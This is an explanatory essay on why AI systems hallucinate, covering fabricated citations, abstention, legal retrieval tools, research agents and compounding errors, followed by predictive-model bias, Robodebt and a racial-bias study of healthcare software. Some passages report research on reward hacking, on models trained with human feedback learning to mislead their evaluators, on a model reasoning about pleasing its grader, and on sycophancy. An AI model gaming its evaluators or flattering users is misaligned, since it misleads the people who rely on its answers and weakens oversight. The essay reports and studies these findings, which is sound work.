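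| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (September 2026) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

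Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, yet more than half of its answers were wrong. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs the last column, which Artificial Analysis does not use as a headline figure. The questions are deliberately hard, so none of these figures estimates the error rate in everyday use.

Scores have risen quickly. When the index launched in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 43 but had the highest accuracy, 67%. It answered 24% of questions wrongly, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus, an earlier model from the same company, Anthropic. If the questions stayed comparable, that drop came entirely from answering more questions correctly. When the newer model did not have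 the right answer, it was more likely than the older one to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

The lowest hallucination rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. The next two models had rates of 12% and 13%. MiniCPM5-1B's low rate doesn't mean it was reliable. Its index was no higher than the leader's 44, and it gave very few wrong answers, so its accuracy was at most about 45%. It must have abstained on, or only partly answered, more than half of the questions.

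### Fake citations and what post-training changes

If later training encourages guessing, post-trained models should invent more than the base models they came from. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether they invent more references. "Reward hacking" here means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal, such as looking well sourced, while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

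The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi tested three base models and three later training stages of each, twelve versions in all, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each version answered every question under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for citations, one that allowed it to admit uncertainty, and one that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. A program and a language model with web search then checked whether the cited works existed.

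Asking for citations raised the estimated share of post-trained responses with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the effect. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. Base models seldom cite anything (one did so in only 5.3% of its responses), so their lower rates don't show that they are more careful. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

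This is good evidence that a request for sources can make a post-trained model less trustworthy. A lawyer who adds "cite two cases" to a prompt as a safety measure may get more invented cases. It is weaker evidence about why this happens. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for rarely cited works. A model is unlikely to remember these, so a difference between them and famous works might have separated a lack of knowledge from a learned habit of supplying something. But fabrication rose about as steeply on the famous works as on the rarely cited ones, where it went from 4.8% to 56.7% over post-training.

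The timing of the increase also counts against a simple explanation based on rewards. Most of it appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The next stage, preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, added less, and the final stage added nothing measurable. Imitating answers that contain references may be enough to teach a model to cite whether or not it has anything to cite. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results.

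Later training could still reinforce the habit. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without information about which cited works existed. It scored the response from a model's final version higher than the one from its base version in 86% of pairs, but this tendency almost vanished when both responses had the same number of citations. The scoring model was rewarding quantity, as would an evaluator who counts sources without opening them.

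The measurements are uncertain too. Naboulsi corrected the figures above after finding that the original checks had accepted some citations too readily. Under the rules registered in advance, the rise in post-trained models was smaller but still large, from 31.7% to 57.2%. In a sample labelled by hand, and only by Naboulsi, the checking system found 78% of the fabricated citations, but 22% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real. The study also included none of the leading commercial models.

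### When the right answer is among the candidates

A model can answer wrongly even when it assigned some probability to the right answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities Qwen and Llama models assigned to the first token of a short answer. They added up the probabilities of every token that could begin a correct answer, since one place or person may have several names. If the total was at least 20% and the model still answered wrongly, they called it a commitment failure.

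Among nine post-trained models, commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often give a wrong answer when they know the right one, but about 80% of the cases don't show this, because the wrong answer began with the same token as the right one. If the correct answer is "Adam Smith" and the model outputs "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured the economist.

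The stricter cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C", which begin different names for the cathedral, had probabilities of 24%, 12% and 13%, or 49% in total. The software chose "Mos", which begins a different answer, because it always chose the most likely token and "Mos" had 31%. A method that grouped different names for the same thing could fix such an error without retraining.

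Splitting support for the right answer across several tokens was typical of small models and base models. In the largest post-trained models, nearly all of that support was on one token, but the wrong token was even more probable. For the largest Qwen model, the wrong token was on average about 1.65 times as probable as all the correct beginnings together. Such a model gave the right answer substantial probability but favoured another one, which is quite different from knowing the answer and failing to say it.

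In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size in post-trained models, from 31% to 57% for Qwen and from 33% to 49% for Llama, but stayed near 30% in base models of every size. Post-training therefore seems to make models more decisive when they are wrong as well as when they are right, so anyone who reads a firm answer as a sign of knowledge will be misled more often by a large assistant. The test used two open-weight model families and questions with answers of only a few tokens, so the result may not carry over to long recommendations.

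### A late signal to abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced any text. They compared the scores of the best token for starting an answer and the best token for starting an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

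That difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had usable information about which questions they could not answer. On average, though, it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The figure ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total that determines the next token. This let Nguyen and colleagues measure how much each component pushed the model towards answering or abstaining. They then put an adjustable gate on each component and trained the gates to find which components the decision depended on, typically about 5% of them. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and their contributions added up. Those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often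 too weak to outweigh them.

Earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues traced some hallucinations to circuits that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Recognizing a person's name isn't enough to justify an answer if the model lacks the relevant fact about them. A misfire in one of these circuits could lead the model to treat the name as familiar and answer anyway. For example, the invented chest-pain tool might recognize a famous cardiologist's name and attribute to her a trial she never ran.

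None of this shows that scoring caused the models to overcommit. Nguyen and colleagues studied only post-trained models, and the early push towards answering might already exist in base models, which learn from text where an answer usually follows a question.

### Pressure from the question

A user can unintentionally make guessing more likely by phrasing a question as if it has one answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, one replied "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another described an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None asked for context, although the four letters could stand for many things.

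*PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models handle questions with false premises by asking about terms and entities that do not exist. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what such a term meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The models therefore often had enough information to reject the term, but a question about its meaning led them to skip checking whether it existed.

Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases and Mistral in 33.9%, compared with 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models than these still have the problem. According to Nguyen and colleagues, large evaluations have found that even leading models do not reliably abstain when a question has a false premise, lacks context or is about the future, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes this.

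Suppose a doctor misremembers a name and asks the invented chest-pain tool how to interpret a risk score that no one has published. The tool might supply a plausible table of cut-offs. She would be safer asking first whether the score exists and who published it, though given the 16.2% figure, she should probably still look it up. A programmer who asks which software package reads an obscure file format likewise assumes that one exists, and the reply may name a package that doesn't.

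Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or say what will please them, even when the answer is wrong. A doctor who writes "this looks muscular to me, do you agree?" includes a conclusion in the question, and an assistant trained on human approval may have learned that agreement earns higher ratings. The evidence that training can have this sort of effect is partly indirect. Naboulsi cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators although nobody had trained them to. Naboulsi also describes a more extreme test, in which Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable scoring and flagged reasoning about pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. They chose the tasks for their exploitable scoring, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary assistants flatter their users.

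A neutral question, such as "What are the likely causes of this pain, and what is the evidence against each?", avoids some of this pressure because it doesn't reveal which answer the doctor prefers. But her questions may still contain premises she doesn't know are false.

### What abstention achieves and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model it may abstain. In Naboulsi's study, a prompt stating that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, counting base and post-trained models together. Naboulsi also reports that in Ren and colleagues' (2026) study of science questions, prompts that discouraged invalid shortcuts and permitted abstention raised the abstention rate of leading models from 0% to 27.3%. Prompts clearly change behaviour, but the AA-Omniscience prompt already includes an instruction to answer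 only if confident, and GPT-5 still answered about half of the questions wrongly.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on human or AI feedback reduces hallucinations. But the content of the training matters. They also cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it first lowered hallucination and later raised it.

A model that abstains more often also withholds some answers it would have got right. In *PhantomBench*, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones. A low hallucination rate on invented terms may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to abstain, so any test of abstention should include questions that have answers.

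Separating the two kinds of question more accurately reduces this problem. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components that drive the decision to answer or abstain, and used it instead of the model's own preference. The classifier made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The improvement carried over to benchmarks they had not used in training. Such a classifier needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial assistant generally do not have.

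Whether a given remedy is worth using depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose it removes 50 wrong answers and 100 right ones from a large set. Under binary grading, the model loses 100 points. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, the remedy still lowers the score by 50. With a 3-point penalty it raises the score by 50, and with a 9-point penalty by 350. In general, a remedy raises the score when the penalty multiplied by the number of wrong answers removed exceeds the number of right answers lost. A developer who wants a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would reject this remedy, but a hospital that considers an error 9 times as bad as a missed right answer should accept it.

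## Why search, documents and long chains of steps do not remove the errors

Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to a model's prompt before it answers, which can supply facts that were missing from its training data. In 2023, LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, promised its customers "hallucination-free" legal citations on this basis. Tests since then suggest that retrieval reduces errors, but the ones that remain can be harder to spot than an invented case because they come with a link to a real document.

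### From question to citation

A retrieval system first turns the user's question into a search. Some systems look for passages that share keywords with the question, and others convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for passages with similar numbers. The best matches go into the prompt, and the model then generates an answer token by token as usual. The model may generate the citations along with the answer, or the system may add them afterwards.

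For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The search returned a real case, probably because one of the parties was called William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. The tool then presented the case as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions. The link led to a genuine case, but a different judge wrote it, and only one later decision outside the same dispute has cited it.

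The search can also return a passage that is out of date or no longer valid. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that overturned it. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land without mentioning that the court in the cited case had struck the law down. Both errors occurred even though the right document was available.

The model can also misread a passage. A tool from Westlaw, a big legal database, reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided on a question about fraudulent loans. In another answer, it treated a company's statement about its own policy as the court's ruling. When the documents contain no answer, the model may invent a plausible one. The Westlaw tool, for example, described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

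Sometimes the Westlaw tool repeated a claim from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad sources removed the citation that would have exposed the error.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited source is real, supports the claim, applies in the right jurisdiction and is still in force on the relevant date. Medical guidelines raise similar problems. The invented chest-pain tool could cite a genuine guideline that covers a different blood test, or retrieve a rule but miss the exception two pages later.

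### The first test of the commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing. Between March and May 2024, they ran the questions through three commercial tools and scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals, and correct answers without proper citations, counted as incomplete. Another scorer, without seeing the original labels, gave the same label to 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

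The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers. That column and the hallucination figure for Ask Practical Law AI are approximate because they are calculated from the other published percentages.

| Tool (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
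| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI searched a much smaller collection of documents than Lexis+ AI and usually failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time, so its similar hallucination rate does not mean it is as safe. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

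GPT-4 without documents hallucinated more than any of the three tools, so retrieval probably helped. The comparison may overstate how much retrieval helped, because GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages a model from declining to answer.

These figures are out of date. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the results to current products. But the same article reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently used after August 2025. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that newer versions still make mistakes.

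### Later tests of legal research

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest, though it used a different task. It posed 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states, such as whether a given state lets people claim benefits while starting a business. The correct answers came from tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and the one from Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to every question.

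The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws on the official list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. It often cited laws on a related subject. For example, it treated permission to deduct child support from benefits as permission to deduct food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI gave far fewer false positives but found only 29% of the laws. Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states the user asked about at once. When Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

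A third tool, STARA, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, so its score suggests that better retrieval can prevent many errors. It still sometimes presented expired rules as current, including a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The researchers checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives and found that 135 were real laws the government lawyers had missed, which raised its accuracy to 92%. This corrected score can't be fairly compared with the other two tools' scores, because some of the researchers had helped to build STARA and they checked the commercial tools' errors less thoroughly.

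*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models, on 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. It checked each claim in their answers separately. The best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its data protection answers and 8% of its civil code answers. Across the eight systems, most of the flawed answers contained only one such claim, so a reader may have to check every claim to find it.

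The researchers then retested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. They conclude that the main patterns held, but the best system lost its lead. On the new civil code questions, GPT-5 with keyword search had a bad claim in 34% of its answers, tied for second worst of the six, compared with 8.5% for GPT-4 with the meaning-based search. A law firm that chose a product from the first set of results could have chosen badly. The exact percentages also need caution, because for some systems the paper reports more answers with a contradicted claim than answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim, which is impossible under its own definitions.

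Lawyers would not necessarily do better without AI. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Four AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, on a scale that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, while lawyers working without generative AI averaged 69%. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers and the three specialist legal products all did worse on these questions, while ChatGPT, the fourth product, did about as well as on the others. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that none of the market leaders took part, so the result is weak evidence about the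 products that Magesh and colleagues tested.

### Citations in AI research reports

Research agents are language models that run many searches, open pages and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports on 130 research questions, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim it was cited for.

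For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims, so clicking a link and seeing a relevant headline is a poor way to check a claim.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when there are too many to combine.

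Their scoring method could explain some of the low scores. A language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. If several sentences without citations came before one with a citation, the software treated the citation as covering all of them. The citation might have applied only to the last sentence, so some of the "unsupported" claims may have had no citation. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

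Even with perfect search, a model can still misread the papers it finds. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines answers to questions about whether anyone has already studied a research topic, and in one test it gave six systems the relevant papers directly. The systems claimed 38 times that a supplied paper closely matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 100%. In many answers with such errors elsewhere in the study, the system also acknowledged that the question was still open, so a sensible overall conclusion did not guarantee accurate descriptions of the papers.

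### What a summary leaves out

A citation check covers only what the answer contains, so *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their statements, and citation thoroughness is the share of valid links between statements and sources that the answer cites. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten valid links between the statements and the sources, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

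The same distinction applies to medical summaries. Suppose the hypothetical chest-pain tool summarises a long record that contains 20 facts relevant to the decision. Of the summary's 10 statements, 9 each report one of these facts correctly and 1 is invented. The summary is 90% accurate but includes only 45% of the relevant facts. If one of the 11 missing facts is that the patient's pain spread to the left arm, leaving it out could do more harm than the invented statement.

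Omissions are also harder to catch, because nothing in the summary will prompt the doctor to look for the missing symptom. To find an omission in a note generated from a recorded conversation, she would have to remember the conversation or listen to it again. A vendor that reports only the rate of invented statements could lower that rate by making its summaries shorter.

### What step-by-step reasoning can fix

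Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, generate intermediate steps before they answer. This helps when the prompt already contains everything the model needs, as in counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK or multiplying 17 by 24. For the multiplication, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Each step is easier than producing the final number at once.

Writing out more reasoning steps does not give a model knowledge of a court decision it never learned. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, got 236 of its 681 mentions of laws and precedents wrong, or 35%, when it received no sample answers. Overall, 67% of the mentions of precedents were wrong, compared with 15% for laws. Error rates fell when the researchers added the text of the relevant laws to the prompt, which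 suggests that much of the problem is missing knowledge.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline in newer models. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

It is less clear whether reasoning reduces how often models abstain. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, but only GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA, so the rest of a model's training evidently matters a great deal. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in whether they reason.

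### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that prepares a legal brief or reviews a patient's history may take dozens of steps, such as searching, extracting a date and applying a rule. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. If p is 99%, that chance is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100 steps. If p is 95%, it is about 36% for 20 steps.

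The chance of an error grows in a similar way with the number of claims in an answer. In the study by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per data protection answer, and about 1.5% of them were bad. If the errors were independent, about 24% of the answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 20%. For the civil code, with 7.5 claims per answer and 1.2% of them bad, the same calculation gives 9%, and the actual figure was 8%. Both estimates are slightly high, as we would expect if errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

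Checking each step can make the whole task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a check after each of the 20 steps catches every error, and the agent then repeats the failed step once with the same 99% chance of success. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000, so the whole task succeeds 99.8% of the time. Some programming tasks come close to this because tests fail when the code is wrong, but an invented date triggers no such failure.

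Real checks are less reliable. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims about the supplied papers but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. If a check with the same rates followed each of our 20 steps, and the agent always fixed the errors it caught, the chance of an error-free task would rise from 82% to about 96%. But the agent would also reject about five correct steps per task, and repeating them could introduce new errors.

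*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that research agents can make their own reports worse by revising them. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations per report. Another agent, Sonar, removed every citation from 68% of its reports after reflecting on its own draft. A third, DR Tulu, was more stable, so the damage depends on the system.

The formula also leaves out the effect of one error on later steps. Suppose the invented chest-pain tool first extracts the time the pain started, and records six hours ago instead of one. It then searches for the rule on pain lasting more than three hours, finds a genuine guideline that allows such patients to go home after one normal blood test, and recommends sending the patient home. Every step after the first was correct given its input, and checking the citation would reveal nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, someone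 would have to go back to the patient's record or ask the patient when the pain began.

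## When a model is too simple for the decision, and when simple is enough

A predictive model that is too simple can give the same kind of patient the wrong risk every time. But in many other cases, a model with two or four inputs does about as well as one with thousands, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to whether a model is good enough.

### Three sources of error

Suppose developers train the same type of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of past patients, and then apply every version to one new patient. Let y be that patient's outcome (1 for a heart attack, 0 for none), f(x) the true risk for patients with the recorded facts x, and f̂(x) the risk that one version gives. Writing E for an average over training samples and outcomes, the expected squared error is

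E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)) + Var(y | x).

The first term is the square of the statistical bias, which is the gap between the average version's answer and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the versions scatter around their average. The third is irreducible noise. Even someone who knew the risk was exactly 8% could not say which patients would have heart attacks. For a yes-or-no outcome, this term equals f(x) × (1 − f(x)). The noise is irreducible only for a given set of facts, because a new blood test might split the patients at 8% into some at 1% and others at 30%.

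Suppose the patient's true risk is 8%, and the versions of a simple model estimate it at 3% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The squared bias is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the noise is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The expected squared error is the sum of these, 0.0762, compared with 0.0736 for a perfect model. The simple model scores almost as well as a perfect one, but its average estimate is below the invented hospital's 5% threshold for admission, and the patient's true risk is above it.

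A more flexible model usually has less bias but more variance, which can lead to overfitting and unstable advice.

### Why more data does not help

Collecting more cases reduces variance because the versions become more alike. It doesn't reduce bias, so more text would not have helped the trigram model.

Suppose a very simple version of the invented chest-pain tool ignores diabetes. Of 1,000 patients, 900 do not have diabetes and have a true heart attack risk of 3%, while the other 100 have diabetes and a true risk of 12%. The tool gives every patient the average risk, 3.9%, and advises sending them all home. That average is right, because 39 of the 1,000 will have a heart attack. But the tool overstates the risk by 0.9 percentage points for each patient without diabetes and understates it by 8.1 percentage points for each patient with diabetes.

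Only the large errors change any decisions, and they change a hundred. Admitting the patients with diabetes would cause 88 needless admissions but avoid 12 missed heart attacks, and this hospital counts those 12 as equal to 228 needless admissions. If the developers trained the tool on a million patients instead, its estimate would stay even closer to 3.9%.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made errors of this kind using a fixed rule, without machine learning. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the department used the tax office's figures for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income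 they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that their reported income was correct. If they failed to, it demanded that they repay the supposed overpayment.

Suppose someone earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 13,000 dollars in total, then lost the job and drew benefits for the second half. The person correctly reported no earnings in those last 13 fortnights. The rule divides 13,000 by 26 and gets 500 dollars for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden 6,500 dollars. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, the rule would produce a debt of 200 dollars a fortnight, or 2,600 dollars in total, even though the person owes nothing.

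The rule's estimate is 500 dollars too low in each working fortnight and 500 dollars too high in each benefit fortnight. These errors cancel out over the year, but only the benefit fortnights can create a debt, so every error that affects the debt goes against the recipient.

Robodebt's income-averaging rule gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which summarises a report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out that a steady income is unlikely for many people who do not work standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. More accurate yearly figures would not have helped either group, because the department needed to know when people had earned the money.

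The scheme began in 2015 and looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to account for fortnights several years earlier. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at 1.73 billion Australian dollars, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with social security law. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

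The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the Robodebt scheme broke the law on how to calculate income, frequently produced inaccurate results, and caused recipients and their families suffering. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

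The scheme lasted more than four years for reasons beyond its bad formula. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services had advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful, and that the proposal put to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In April 2017, after public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

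Even so, the department could have exposed the problem with averaging before launch by collecting payslips from a few hundred recipients with irregular work and counting how often the averaged figure matched what they earned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and document the assumptions behind measures like this one. These changes would make such a test easier for outsiders.

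### A target that is too simple

A model can also be too simple in what it predicts, however many inputs it has. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs and medical records. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme.

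At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Records can miss undiagnosed conditions, but the laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney disease.

The software did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including poverty-related barriers to care, low trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the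 reasons, accurate cost predictions understated the needs of Black patients, and a developer who checked only those predictions would have missed the problem.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

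They also trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
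| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict reasonably well by ordinary measures, yet the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients. Doctors could also refer patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of this difference. The group that enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been enrolled at random.

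The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is encouraging, but the new target included predicted health, so a smaller gap in health was to be expected, and the figure doesn't show whether any patient became healthier.

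With a poor target, adding inputs can make the selection worse. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) describes two models for the same sort of programme, one with 128 predictors and one with 150. The smaller model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients. This could happen if, for example, people who live far from a clinic see doctors less often. Adding distance would then improve the model's prediction of cost but make its score a worse measure of need, because sick patients in remote areas would get lower scores.

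### Rules with very few parts

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for simple rules. A linear model adds up weighted facts, and statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes called a model improper if its weights were chosen any other way. In the simplest version, an analyst picks relevant facts, puts them on a common scale, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and weights them equally. This rule predicted outcomes better than the average human judge in the studies Dawes compared, which included predictions of students' grades.

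Splitting error into bias and variance helps explain why. Equal weights aren't fitted to data, so their variance is zero. Their bias is often small too, because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking of cases when each fact pushes the outcome in a consistent direction. But the method depends heavily on choosing the right facts. An equal-weight rule for chest pain would still fail patients with diabetes if the analyst left diabetes off the list.

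### COMPAS and the two-variable model

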